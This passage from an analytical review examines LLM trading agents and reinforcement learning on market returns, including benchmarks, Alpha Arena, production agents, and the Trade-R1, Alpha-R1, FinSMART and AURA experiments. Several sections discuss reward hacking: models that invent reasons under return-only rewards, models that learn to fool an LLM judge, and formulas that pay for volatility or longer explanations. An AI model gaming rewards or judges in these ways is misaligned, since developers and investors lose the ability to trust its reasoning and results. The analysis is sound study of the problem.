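| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
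| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The total return is a median over repeated runs and the other columns are averages, so the parts don't add up to the total. Over the same period, the index returned 36.9%.

Five models beat the index, but none of them gained much from choosing stocks. Selection alpha was negative for nine of the ten models and +0.2 points for the other, Claude Opus 4.7. Every model earned between 47 and 71 points from market and style exposure combined. Kimi-K2.6 lost money because its stock choices lost more than those exposures earned.

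The rankings by return and by alpha differ sharply only near the top, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as sharply different. GPT-5.5 came second by return and sixth by alpha, while Claude Opus 4.7 came fourth by return and first by alpha. The bottom four models are in the same order in both rankings, and the rank correlation over all ten is 0.83. Return identified the worst stock pickers reasonably well here because the agents had fairly similar exposures. Training on returns could remove that similarity, since a model could raise its reward by changing its exposures.

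The alphas are reported without margins of error, so the gap between +0.2 and −0.7 may be due to chance. The nine style factors are all calculated from prices and trading volumes and don't account for industry, so a portfolio concentrated in one booming industry could appear to show stock-picking skill.

Trading costs explain part of the spread in total returns. The four weakest models bought and sold between 73 and 101 times their capital per year. At the benchmark's fees, trading 100 times capital in a year costs about 10% of that capital.

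### A lean toward volatile, recently risen stocks

The benchmark also included eighteen conventional machine-learning models trained on older Chinese price data. Like the language models, they tended to hold stocks that had risen over the past year and stood near their 52-week highs. But the language models' holdings were on average 0.23 standard deviations more volatile than the typical stock, while the conventional models' were 0.66 standard deviations less volatile. The language models' largest tilt, at 1.06 standard deviations, was toward stocks that had been rising during the trading day.

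In a worked example, Step-3.5-Flash used its screening tool to find the 15 stocks with the highest 20-day returns, then proposed putting 10% of its money into the top one. A return-based reward would probably have strengthened this habit, since style exposure added at least 11.8 points to every model's return in this period.

The volatility tilt is mild, but the agents' portfolios could still be much riskier than others with similar returns. The best conventional model returned 86.6%, almost the same as Qwen3.6-Plus, but its maximum drawdown was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and its Sharpe ratio was 2.02, compared with 1.13. A reward based on raw returns would score the two almost equally.

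### Ninety-one runs in three US markets

In the rta-bench-1 benchmark, Wang tested six models on 56 of today's largest US companies in three periods, with 91 runs in all. The agents placed orders after every fifth trading day and could hold up to ten stocks. The table shows results for the runs with disguised names and dates, alongside those of an S&P 500 fund and a simple trend-following rule.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Models' average returns, lowest to highest | Average share of money in stocks | Trend-following rule |
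|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 (rising) | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% | +19.0% |
| 2022 (falling) | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% | −5.9% |
| 2020 (crash and rebound) | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% | +67.4% |

The agents trailed the market in 2026 and lost less than it did in 2022, in both cases largely because they held so much cash. Their market betas ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, so the untrained models started with less market exposure than an index fund, and training them on a return-based reward could increase it considerably.

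No run had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence on its own because one year of returns can reveal only a very large alpha. The average alpha over all 91 runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to +0.1%), so the typical agent's stock choices probably added nothing.

In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return when negative contributions are counted as positive. For example, if the market contributed +6 points, a growth tilt −1 and alpha −2, exposure would account for 7 of the 9 points, or 78%.

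The agents also timed the market badly in 2020. They held an average of 69% of their money in stocks when prices peaked in February, 14% at the March low, and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the rebound was over. In backtests covering two decades and more than 100 stocks, strategies in which a language model decided when to buy and sell were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. Much of the advantage they had shown in shorter tests disappeared. Wang's agents, by contrast, held mostly cash when the market fell in 2022.

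Agents took on more market exposure when they saw real names and dates. In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect, the run with names and dates had the higher beta in 38, and the average difference across all 43 pairs was 0.21. Alpha was statistically significant no more often in the runs with names and dates.

### Comparing trades with random picks

Alpha gives one noisy number per run, but most agents made dozens or hundreds of trades that can also be tested for skill. Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random stock from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents' 91 runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected at each end by chance.

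The same comparison for whole portfolios replaces each agent's holdings with random stocks from the same sectors and keeps the daily weights. This preserves how much the agent invested and when, so the test isolates its choice of companies. On average, the agents' returns were at the 48th percentile of the random portfolios' returns. When the replacements came from any sector, the average was the 55th percentile, so the agents may have benefited slightly from choosing sectors.

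Twenty trading days after a decision, the stocks that agents had sold were 0.94% ahead of the S&P 500 fund, almost the same as the 1.01% lead of the stocks they had bought. Both groups beat the fund because the stock list contains companies that are among the largest today. An equal investment in all 56 stocks would have returned 40.1% in 2020, more than double the fund's return.

The reasons the agents gave for their trades did not reliably explain their returns. All five models that traded regularly tended to buy stocks with positive news, and news was the stated reason for 29% of decisions in one set of runs. But the news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the following week's return relative to the market. In 18 paired tests with two of the models, removing the headlines changed the return by an average of −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Showing each company's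 headlines under another company's label had no clear effect either.

### Two runs of the same model

The same agent can trade differently in the same market from one run to the next. In Wang's tests, two runs of one model with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups had returns that differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In 2026, the gap between the best and worst models' average returns was 8.7 points.

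If the results of repeated runs follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. A developer would then need about 13 runs of each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between them. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take more than 80 runs of each. The result would still apply only to the market period tested.

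The three Claude models had only one run for each combination of period and disguise, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 25.4% return in 2020, the highest average for any model in that period, comes from a single run. The model also leaned toward growth stocks, which did well that year.

### Prompt rules change how much agents invest

Wang also tested whether better instructions would improve trading. In a first study, three models traded nine large stocks and index funds under four added risk rules, including a cash reserve in uncertain markets and a limit of 25% of capital per stock. Returns rose by 7.3 points on average, and eight of the nine pairs improved. These higher returns do not by themselves show that the rules made the agents better investors.

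The gain, however, came mostly from how much the agents held in stocks and when, which accounted for 8.3 of the 9.0 points added when daily returns are summed without compounding. The choice of stocks added only 1.0 point, and trades on decision days lost 0.3.

A second study ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice in each period, and the same four rules instead lowered the average return by 7.5 points, although the interval included a gain. The rules helped in the 2022 decline but hurt in the 2020 rebound. An instruction to keep half the money in cash had a similar effect, raising the return by 24.3 points in 2022 and lowering it by 24.8 in 2020.

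The agents followed instructions reliably. One rule, which required 30% cash when market conditions looked uncertain or dangerous, lowered the share of money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average and reduced it in all six pairs. Maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 percentage points. But none of the rules in the second study helped the agents choose better stocks. A developer who judged these prompts by return in one period would mostly have been choosing a level of market exposure, and training with a return-based reward would mostly select for the same thing.

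### When do agents use leverage?

The findings on leverage appear to conflict, but the agents had received different instructions. Wang had the three models from the first prompt study (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna) trade the same nine stocks and funds in 54 runs across several kinds of account. The margin accounts allowed positions worth up to twice the agent's capital, and the prompt included this limit. None of the models borrowed. Their positions averaged 47% of capital and peaked at 125% in one run because prices moved between decisions.

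In Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the startup Nof1, six models traded real money with leverage. Each received $10,000 in October 2025 to trade six cryptocurrencies through perpetual futures, contracts that allow leveraged bets on rising or falling prices. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models had no special training for the task and a single goal, to maximize profit. The program also showed them their Sharpe ratio to discourage risky behaviour.

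In early trials, the models traded so often that fees consumed their small gains. Nof1 responded by prompting them to take fewer but larger positions, introducing leverage, and tying position size to each model's stated confidence. That confidence had little to do with results. Qwen3 Max usually reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

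This could produce high leverage. In one account the company published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $12,296 in capital and held positions worth $91,219, or 7.4 times as much. Without automatic sell orders, a fall of about 13% in all three of its coins would have wiped out the account. Over the previous 16 hours, the account had gained 20%, while bitcoin, its main holding, had risen less than 3%.

Such gains didn't last. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Claude finished with a loss of $3,081. On 27 October, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but a week later their profits were down to $2,232 and $489. The other four models lost between 31% and 63%. A reward calculated on 27 October would have reinforced Qwen3 Max's and DeepSeek's trading much more strongly than one calculated at the end.

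Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in US technology stocks with eight models, including one contest with high leverage. A May 2026 Bloomberg article in ThinkAdvisor reported that the models lost about a third of their combined capital and made a profit in only 6 of the 32 results. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen again took highly leveraged positions. Nof1 was then preparing another season in which the models could search the web and take several steps before trading.

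### Leverage among agents in production

The largest record comes from agents that ordinary users set up. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed two groups of agents that their own laboratory operated. The more recent group had over 500 agents trading crypto futures between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Users wrote a strategy and adjusted five sliders, including one for risk.

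The median position used 5× leverage, similar to the leverage in Alpha Arena, but the median agent's positions were worth only 0.096 times its account. Leverage is measured against the collateral for a position, which can be a small part of the account. For example, an agent with $10,000 can set aside $200 as collateral for a $1,000 position. That position has 5× leverage, but its market exposure is only a tenth of the account's value.

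| Test | Instructions | Market | Measured leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| rta-bench-1 margin accounts | Told that positions could reach 2× capital | Nine large US stocks and index funds | Average 0.47× the account, maximum 1.25× |
| Alpha Arena, first season | Maximize profit with fewer, larger positions | Six cryptocurrencies | 7.4× the account in one published example |
| Users' agents | Set by each user's strategy and sliders | About 100 futures, mostly crypto | Median 5× per position, 0.096× the account |

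Instructions and settings seem to explain more of this than any fixed tendency of the models to take risks. Among users' agents, each step up on the risk slider added about 0.4× to a position's leverage, and agents closely followed any leverage level that users named in their strategy. The comparison between tests is rough, though, because the tests differed in models and markets as well as instructions. Alpha Arena's models also varied a lot when given the same prompt. A cleaner experiment would give the same models the same margin account and change only the stated goal.

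Training could still teach a model to borrow, despite the cautious result from the margin accounts. If no rollout borrows, group-relative training has no borrowing to reinforce at first. But position sizes vary between rollouts, and larger positions earn more in a rising market, so training could increase position sizes step by step until the model starts to borrow.

The users' agents also ignored volatility when they chose leverage. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the asset's recent volatility, and the median leverage was 5× in every group. The exchange forced the sale of 0.7% of positions in the least volatile group and 4.3% in the most volatile group because losses had nearly used up their collateral.

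Asking for more careful reasoning didn't help. The laboratory tried prompts that required agents to calculate how far the price could move before a forced sale. Agents included the figure in 45% of the replies that opened a position, but chose the same sizes. Those positions ended in forced sales 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. In simulations, attaching automatic exit orders to every position improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing very large losses.

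The agents borrowed without being able to predict prices. About 78% of their new positions were bets on rising prices. They tended to buy after a rise. On average, prices had gone up 1.4% in the four hours before a purchase and were roughly flat over the next four. In a four-day comparison in August, the agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange.

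Accounts that use the same model can make similar decisions. In the earlier group, which traded real cryptocurrency in February and March, all 3,454 active accounts used the same Qwen model, and 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit.

### Would newer models do better?

The two stock benchmarks fill different gaps in the evidence. Wang's benchmark tested small to mid-sized models, so larger ones might do better, while KTD-FIN tested several companies' leading models of early 2026 but gave them no news. Each benchmark's main results come from a single standard prompt and from trading stocks of large companies, whose share prices quickly reflect news. An agent with private data, or one that studies small companies, might gain more from good analysis.

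Barton and colleagues ran the most direct test of a stronger model. They replayed 416 situations from their production records with three models, including Claude Fable 5, and scored each model by how far its decisions fell short of the best achievable result. The average shortfalls were all between 2.63 and 2.64 percentage points, too close to tell the models apart. In a version where the models had to trade, Claude Fable 5 was much more consistent. When asked again, it changed its choice in 35% of situations, compared with at least 90% for two Qwen models. But its choices were no more profitable, and it cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheaper Qwen model.

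The replay covered only seven days of short-term trading in crypto futures, where even an excellent analyst may have little useful information. It is much weaker evidence about whether a stronger model could choose good companies to hold for a year.

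## What happens when a language model is trained on market returns?

Training on market returns can raise a language model's returns on later data, but the published experiments don't establish that it teaches investment skill. In the most informative comparison, Sun and colleagues' Trade-R1 project trained the same model on market returns alone and on two rewards that also depended on the quality of its reasoning. Other projects have penalized badly reasoned decisions, rewarded models only for getting the direction right, or rewarded accurate forecasts instead of profits.

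### The Trade-R1 experiment

The model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a summary of the day's market news, price trends and comments from executives and analysts. It also assigned the model one of 15 investing styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends or for distressed companies with new management. The model replied with stocks to buy or sell.

All training used Chinese market news from July 2024 to June 2025. The researchers tested the models on Chinese and US stocks from July to October 2025, so the US test measures how well the training carried over to a market they weren't trained on.

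The market-only version's reward was its picks' ten-day excess return over the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, minus 0.3 percentage points for trading costs. The model therefore couldn't earn a reward just by matching a rising index. Sun and colleagues argue that such a reward still produces "momentum machines", which memorize past winners and invent reasons for buying them.

### The three-way reasoning check

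The other two versions added a reasoning check. A program first searches the prompt for passages that mention each chosen stock, and keeps those closest in meaning to the model's answer. This shortens the judge's reading from about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) to 10,000. The judge, a language model called Doubao-seed-1.8, then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- factuality, for whether the evidence supports the reasoning
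- deduction, for whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- consistency, for whether the decision fits the evidence

The reasoning score *s* is the average of the three scores. Suppose the model recommends a company because its sales rose and it has a new chief executive, but the news mentions only the rise in sales. The judge might give 0.5 for factuality, 1 for deduction and 0.9 for consistency, so *s* would be 0.8.

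The fixed version of the reward adds a bonus for reasoning to the market reward *r*:

$$R_{\text{fixed}} = r + 2s$$

If *r* is in percentage points, perfect reasoning counts as much as 2 points of excess return. But if a 5% return entered the formula as 0.05, the reasoning bonus would outweigh any realistic profit.

The dynamic version multiplies the market reward instead:

$$R_{\text{dynamic}} = \begin{cases} r(0.5+s) & \text{if } r>0 \\ r(2-s) & \text{if } r\le 0 \end{cases}$$

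Better reasoning always raises the reward, for losses as well as gains. The reward for a 10% gain ranges from 5 with the worst reasoning to 15 with the best, and the reward for a 10% loss ranges from −20 to −10.

Simply multiplying *r* by *s* would not work, because a low reasoning score would shrink the penalty for a loss. When Sun and colleagues tried it, the model's reasoning score averaged 0.711 on profitable trades but only 0.578 on losing ones. With the dynamic reward, the score on losing trades was 0.966.

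### Better explanations, similar returns

In China, the reasoning check greatly improved the model's explanations but hardly changed its returns. The figures for the models are averages over five runs.

| China, July–October 2025 | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Reasoning score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 index | 17.9% | 3.31 | 4.2% | | |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 9.8% | 0.897 | 0.019 |
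| Market-only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 10.9% | 0.437 | 0.225 |
| Fixed reasoning bonus | 39.4% | 3.07 | 12.0% | 0.956 | 0.004 |
| Dynamic reward | 37.8% | 3.04 | 12.0% | 0.974 | 0.001 |

Market-only training halved the reasoning score and raised the hallucination rate, a measure of invented claims, from 0.019 to 0.225. With the dynamic reward, the hallucination rate was 0.001. The market-only results are good evidence that a return-based reward can damage a model's explanations even when the reward subtracts the index.

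The dynamic version returned only 0.1 points more than the market-only version, while the standard deviation of returns across runs was about 1.7 points. The index had a higher Sharpe ratio, and its drawdown was less than half that of any model.

| United States, July–October 2025 | Return (± standard deviation between runs) | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Reasoning score | Hallucination rate |
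|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 10.4% | 2.42 | 3.0% | | |
| Untrained model | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 2.18 | 5.1% | 0.774 | 0.069 |
| Market-only | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 1.71 | 5.6% | 0.659 | 0.141 |
| Fixed reasoning bonus | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 1.47 | 5.9% | 0.758 | 0.092 |
| Dynamic reward | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 1.95 | 5.4% | 0.777 | 0.080 |

In the US, the untrained model had a higher average return than all three trained versions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the dynamic reward carries over to new markets better than the alternatives. The dynamic version beat the market-only version by 2.7 points, but the standard error of that gap is about 2 points, so it could easily be chance. The dynamic version's reasoning score was almost identical to the untrained model's. In this market, the check seems to have prevented damage from training on returns but not to have improved the reasoning.

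The reasoning scores call for caution because the same kind of check produced both the training reward and the test score. A model could learn to get higher scores from Doubao without becoming more accurate. A judge from another company, or people checking a sample of claims, would have been a more independent test. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step and acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge.

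The source of the returns is also unclear. Even the untrained model earned nearly twice as much as the Chinese index, perhaps because the models could pick from all stocks on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, including small and newly listed companies, while the CSI 300 holds only large ones. The researchers didn't break the returns down into market beta, style factors and alpha, although they claim that group averaging removes market beta. They therefore didn't test whether the market-only model had really learned to follow momentum.

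Another result suggests that the judge influences which stocks the model buys, as well as how it explains its choices. When Sun and colleagues gave the judge the whole prompt instead of selected passages, the dynamic version's return in the Chinese market was 26.5%, 11 points lower than with selected passages and below the untrained model's return. Selecting better evidence may have helped the model learn, but it may also have steered the model toward a type of stock that happened to do well, such as companies with a lot of news coverage.

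Both markets rose during the test, which contained only about eight non-overlapping ten-day periods. Averaging over five runs reduces the effect of randomness in training and sampling, but all five runs were tested on the same four months.

### How the dynamic reward can pay for volatility

The dynamic formula can reward bets with an expected return of zero, a side effect that Sun and colleagues don't discuss. At a reasoning score of 0.97, about what the dynamic version achieved in China, the formula multiplies gains by 1.47 and losses by 1.03. A bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing 10% would then earn a reward of either +14.7 or −10.3, for an average of +2.2.

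| Reasoning score | Reward for a 10% gain | Reward for a 10% loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | +14.7 | −10.3 | +2.2 |
| 0.75 | +12.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| 0.44 | +9.4 | −15.6 | −3.1 |
| 0 | +5.0 | −20.0 | −7.5 |

For any position with an expected excess return of zero after costs, the average reward is

$$E[R_{\text{dynamic}}] = (s-0.75)\,E|r|$$

Above a reasoning score of 0.75, larger price swings therefore bring a larger reward. If returns follow a bell curve and *s* is 0.97, a position with a ten-day volatility of 2% gets an average reward of 0.35, and one with 8% gets 1.4. A bet that gains 10% or loses 14% with equal probability loses 2% on average, but its average reward is still +0.14.

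Group-relative training may weaken this effect. If rollouts differ only in how much they bet on the same outcome, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives winning and losing groups equal weight, which cancels the bonus for volatility. But the bonus remains when the bets are independent. In a large group where half the rollouts each make a separate 10% bet and the rest match the index, the rollouts that bet have an average advantage of about +0.12 before trading costs.

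The test results don't show that the dynamic reward made the model take more risk. Dividing each version's Chinese return by its Sharpe ratio gives a rough measure of volatility, which is 12.4 for both the market-only and dynamic versions. The dynamic version had a slightly larger drawdown than the market-only version, but so did the fixed version, whose formula doesn't favour volatility. The incentive might have more effect with longer training or a wider choice of risky positions.

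### Penalizing bad reasoning without rewarding volatility

A formula that Jiang and colleagues used to train Alpha-R1 avoids this problem. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the reasoning a penalty *p* between 0 and 10, and the adjusted reward is

$$R = r - |r|\frac{p}{10}$$

Gains and losses count equally when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 2, the reward is 8 for a 10% gain and −12 for a 10% loss. The judge can only reduce the reward, so a bet with an expected excess return of zero never has a positive average reward, however volatile it is.

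Alpha-R1, which also starts from Qwen3-8B, chooses stocks indirectly. Each day it reads a description of the market and selects up to ten of 40 formulas that rank stocks by recent prices and trading volumes. A fixed statistical model combines the selected formulas, and a program buys equal amounts of the ten highest-ranked stocks and holds them for five days.

In 2025, this approach returned 47.9% on S&P 500 stocks, compared with 19.3% for buying and holding the index. On CSI 300 stocks, it returned 40.6%, compared with 22.2% for the index. Its Sharpe ratio was also higher than the index's in both markets. Without reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B in the same system returned only 12.9% on S&P 500 stocks and 15.4% on CSI 300 stocks. This is the largest gain from training on returns among the experiments covered here.

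Jiang and colleagues examined the sources of the returns and estimated market betas between 0.12 and 0.24, with statistically significant alpha in four groups of stocks. Those betas are suspiciously low for portfolios that held only long positions in ordinary shares. One possible reason is that the system traded during the first half-hour of the day. If the portfolio and index returns covered different hours, the regression would understate beta and count some market return as alpha. For the S&P 500 portfolio, raising beta from 0.2 to 1 would reduce the estimated alpha by about 12 percentage points. The remaining alpha would still be large, but it comes from a single year. After Jiang and colleagues adjusted for the number of strategies they might have tried, the evidence fell short of their usual 95% threshold.

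The judge's contribution is less certain than the contribution of the training as a whole. When the researchers removed the judge, the number of formulas the model selected fell from about ten to two. They didn't test that version's returns, and they don't claim that the judge improves returns. Its instructions cover contradictions, unclear writing, invented content, repetition and other irrational statements, and Jiang and colleagues note that a good score doesn't guarantee that a decision will be profitable.

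The experiment also shows why it matters who sets the number of holdings. On S&P 500 stocks, the annualized return rose from 47.9% with ten holdings to 176% with two or three. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign that the highest-ranked stocks carried the strongest signal, which may be true. But those returns would also have given a model a strong incentive to concentrate its bets if it could choose the number of holdings. Alpha-R1 couldn't, because the program fixed the number at ten.

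### Rewarding the direction of a call

*FinSMART* removes the size of the profit from the reward. Its model, based on Llama-3-8B, labels a news article about a company as positive, negative or neutral. A positive label counts as correct only if the stock rises and beats the S&P 500 by more than 0.5 percentage points. A negative label counts as correct only if the stock falls and trails the index by a similar margin.

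| Model's label | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct positive or negative | +2 |
| Correct neutral | +0.1 |
| Opposite of the correct direction | −1.5 |
| Any other error | −1 |

The model gets no more reward for a stock that jumps 20% than for one that rises 1%, provided both beat the index by enough. It also can't choose volatile companies, because each article determines the company. The model therefore can't raise its reward with leverage or lottery-like bets.

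The training used returns from the day each article was published. For Motley Fool articles, the correlation between the untrained model's labels and excess returns was 0.41 on that day but only 0.03 on the next. The reward therefore trained the model mainly to recognize news that accompanies a price move, which is much easier than predicting the next day's move. Some articles may have been written in response to a price move.

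The tests did use next-day returns. From January 2019 to June 2021, a portfolio returned 264.9% by buying the companies with the most positive scores and shorting those with the most negative, with daily returns added rather than compounded. FinDPO, an earlier system built on the same base model but trained on human labels, returned 109.8%. Stock ranking improved much less, with the rank correlation between the model's scores and next-day excess returns rising from 0.053 to 0.061.

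The returns don't include trading costs, which could be large for a portfolio rebuilt every day. If all the holdings changed daily, a cost of 0.05% per trade would subtract about 125 percentage points over the test. Llama 3 came out in 2024, so its original training data could include information about the test period. FinDPO has the same advantage, so the comparison between the two systems is more trustworthy than the size of either return.

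Still, *FinSMART* is evidence that market outcomes can teach a model to rank news slightly better than human labels do. The training included no check on written reasoning.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Guo and colleagues moved further from trading by rewarding forecasts. They named their historical data and research tools BETA, and the models they trained with them AURA. If the prediction *p* and the actual return *y* have the same sign, the score is

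$$100 \times \frac{2\min(|p|,|y|)}{|p|+|y|}$$

A prediction scores zero if it is zero or in the wrong direction. The model can't raise its score by choosing volatile companies, because the task specifies the stock.

Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 24.0 to 47.0 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 27.4 to 54.7. A simple momentum rule scored 42.0, and GLM-5.3, the best general-purpose model tested, scored 52.4. Much of the improvement came from first training the models to imitate example investigations. Reinforcement learning added 6.3 points for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger one.

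The training also reduced the models' bias toward predicting gains. Before training, they predicted a rise in 76% and 72% of tasks, although only 51% of the stocks rose. Afterward, they did so in 55% and 54%. The training tasks ran from 2011 to 2023 and included many falling stocks, so always predicting a rise was a poor strategy. Varied market history may help prevent a model from learning to give the same answer every time, but Guo and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on a single rising year.

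These scores come from tasks that passed the same hindsight screening as the training tasks, which removed cases where the evidence didn't support the outcome. In the last test period, 130 of 412 candidates passed. An investor can't screen out misleading evidence this way, so the results for all candidates are a better guide to how useful the model would be in practice.

| March–June 2026 | Score on 130 screened tasks | Score on all 412 tasks |
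|---|---|---|
| AURA, 30 billion parameters | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| Momentum rule | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| AURA, 8 billion parameters | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 |

The larger AURA model kept its lead on the full set, but the smaller one fell behind the momentum rule.

The scoring rule also encourages forecasts that are too large. Suppose a stock has a 60% chance of gaining 5% and a 40% chance of losing 5%, so its expected return is 1%. A forecast of +1% earns an average score of 20, while a forecast of +5% earns 60. The model therefore scores best by predicting the most likely move, even though an investor needs to know the expected return.

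Training made the forecasts much larger. For the smaller model, the median ratio of the predicted move to the actual one rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Sensible estimates of expected return are usually much smaller than the moves that follow, though Guo and colleagues treat the small initial forecasts as a weakness. They calculate that about 85% of the smaller model's improvement came from predicting the size of moves better, and 15% from getting the direction right more often.

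Larger forecasts account for only part of the gain. Multiplying the untrained model's forecasts by the best constant raised its score only to 31.6, compared with 47.0 for the trained model. Shuffling the trained model's forecasts among tasks with the same horizon cut its score to 28.3. The model had therefore learned something about individual stocks, at least on the screened tasks.

Anyone using these forecasts to set position sizes would need to shrink the forecasts first. In Merton's formula, overestimating the expected return above cash by a factor of five makes the position five times too large. A forecast-accuracy reward can remove the incentive to gamble during training, but a trading program that uses the forecasts unadjusted could reintroduce the excessive risk. Guo and colleagues didn't measure portfolio returns, trading costs or risk.

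Forecast rewards are also partly random because market outcomes are. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learn better when trained to match the price in a busy prediction market instead of the event's final result. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a price near 60 cents indicates that probability directly, while a single result is only yes or no. But a model trained to match market prices learns what traders already believe, which doesn't by itself help it invest better than they do.

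### Does sound reasoning show skill?

Sound reasoning is evidence that a model has read the material properly, but an investor also needs information that the market price doesn't already reflect. Wang found that trading agents chose the right kind of news but acted too late to profit. An explanation such as "profits beat expectations, so I bought the stock" can be accurate and logical even if the price adjusted hours earlier.

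A reasoning check can't separate a lucky pick from a skilled one when both come with a good explanation. Suppose two picks each beat the index by 10 points after costs, one through insight and the other by chance, and both have a reasoning score of 0.97. Each gets 11.9 under the fixed reward and 14.7 under the dynamic reward. Under Alpha-R1's formula, each would get the full 10 if the judge found no fault.

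In their theoretical argument, Sun and colleagues assume that a lucky trade will have a low reasoning score because its explanation can't justify the outcome. This is plausible when the model invents its reasons. But the check compares the decision with the evidence, not with the stock's true expected return, so a fluent and factually correct case for a lucky pick can score close to 1. The dynamic formula cuts the variance of rewards from lucky gains by 75% at a score of 0, but multiplies it by 2.25 at a score of 1.

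The results give little reason to treat the reasoning score as a measure of investment skill. In China, the dynamic version scored more than twice as high as the market-only version, but their returns over the four-month test were almost the same. The test was too short to rule out a long-term benefit from better reasoning.

An example answer in the paper shows how analysis can sound reasonable without being supported by its evidence. The task is to find distressed companies with new management. The model repeatedly notes that it sees no management changes in the news, then suggests that strong earnings might be a sign of restructuring. It recommends five companies, including Webtoon, the food importer Willi-Food and the data-center operator CoreWeave. The earnings figures are real, but they don't show that any of these companies is distressed and has new management.

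Judges can also mistake a particular writing style for good analysis. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) had three language models from different companies grade explanations for simulated trades on a five-point scale. Correct explanations of no more than about 60 tokens scored 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones. The judges agreed fairly well overall but poorly on whether an explanation took account of the portfolio's limits. Some rankings also changed depending on which company's judge was included. A model trained on such grades could raise its reward by writing longer explanations without making better decisions.

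Checks for specific errors are harder to pass with style alone than a judge's general impression. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) assesses reasoning separately from returns by looking for contradictions, arithmetic errors and outdated information. A program can verify many calculations and dates without a judge.

A polished explanation doesn't prove that a model used the evidence it cites, so a developer can also change the evidence and see whether the decision changes. If the model still buys a stock after a reported profit is changed to a loss, the profit probably wasn't the reason for the purchase. The developer would still need results from many later market periods to test whether the evidence predicts returns.

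## Does rewarding risk-adjusted return fix the problem?

Rewarding risk-adjusted return fixes only part of the problem. Dividing return by risk removes the direct reward for leverage, and penalties for losses discourage large bets. But the usual risk measures are calculated from past returns, so a model can still score well by holding the market while it rises steadily, or by taking a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss.

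### The Sharpe ratio

If a portfolio returns *R* with volatility *σ* and cash pays *r*, the Sharpe ratio is

$$S = \frac{E[R] - r}{\sigma}$$

A model that doubles its position with money borrowed at the cash rate doubles both its return above cash and its volatility, so its score, the ratio of the two, doesn't change. The ratio also favours diversification. Splitting money equally between two independent stocks with the same expected return and volatility, instead of holding just one, raises the ratio by 41%.

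Rewarding risk-adjusted return also removes volatile candidates' advantage in a contest, but luck still affects who wins. A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1. Among 100 independent candidates with no skill, the best would therefore score around 2.5, whatever their volatility.

Rewarding a model for its Sharpe ratio still rewards market exposure. An index that returns 5 points more than cash at a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.31. In a calm bull market, where it returns 8 points more than cash at a volatility of 10%, the ratio is 0.8. A model that picked stocks well enough to earn 2 points more than cash at a volatility of 5%, with no market exposure, would have a ratio of 0.4, half the index's ratio in the calm market. Combining the two in the best proportions would give 0.89, so the skill would add only 0.09 to the reward from holding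 the index alone. In the more ordinary market, it would add 0.20.

The ratio also counts large gains as risk. If cash earns nothing, four yearly returns of 10%, 10%, 10% and 50% give a ratio of 1.2. Reducing the last return to 20% would raise the ratio to 2.9, even though the investor would earn less.

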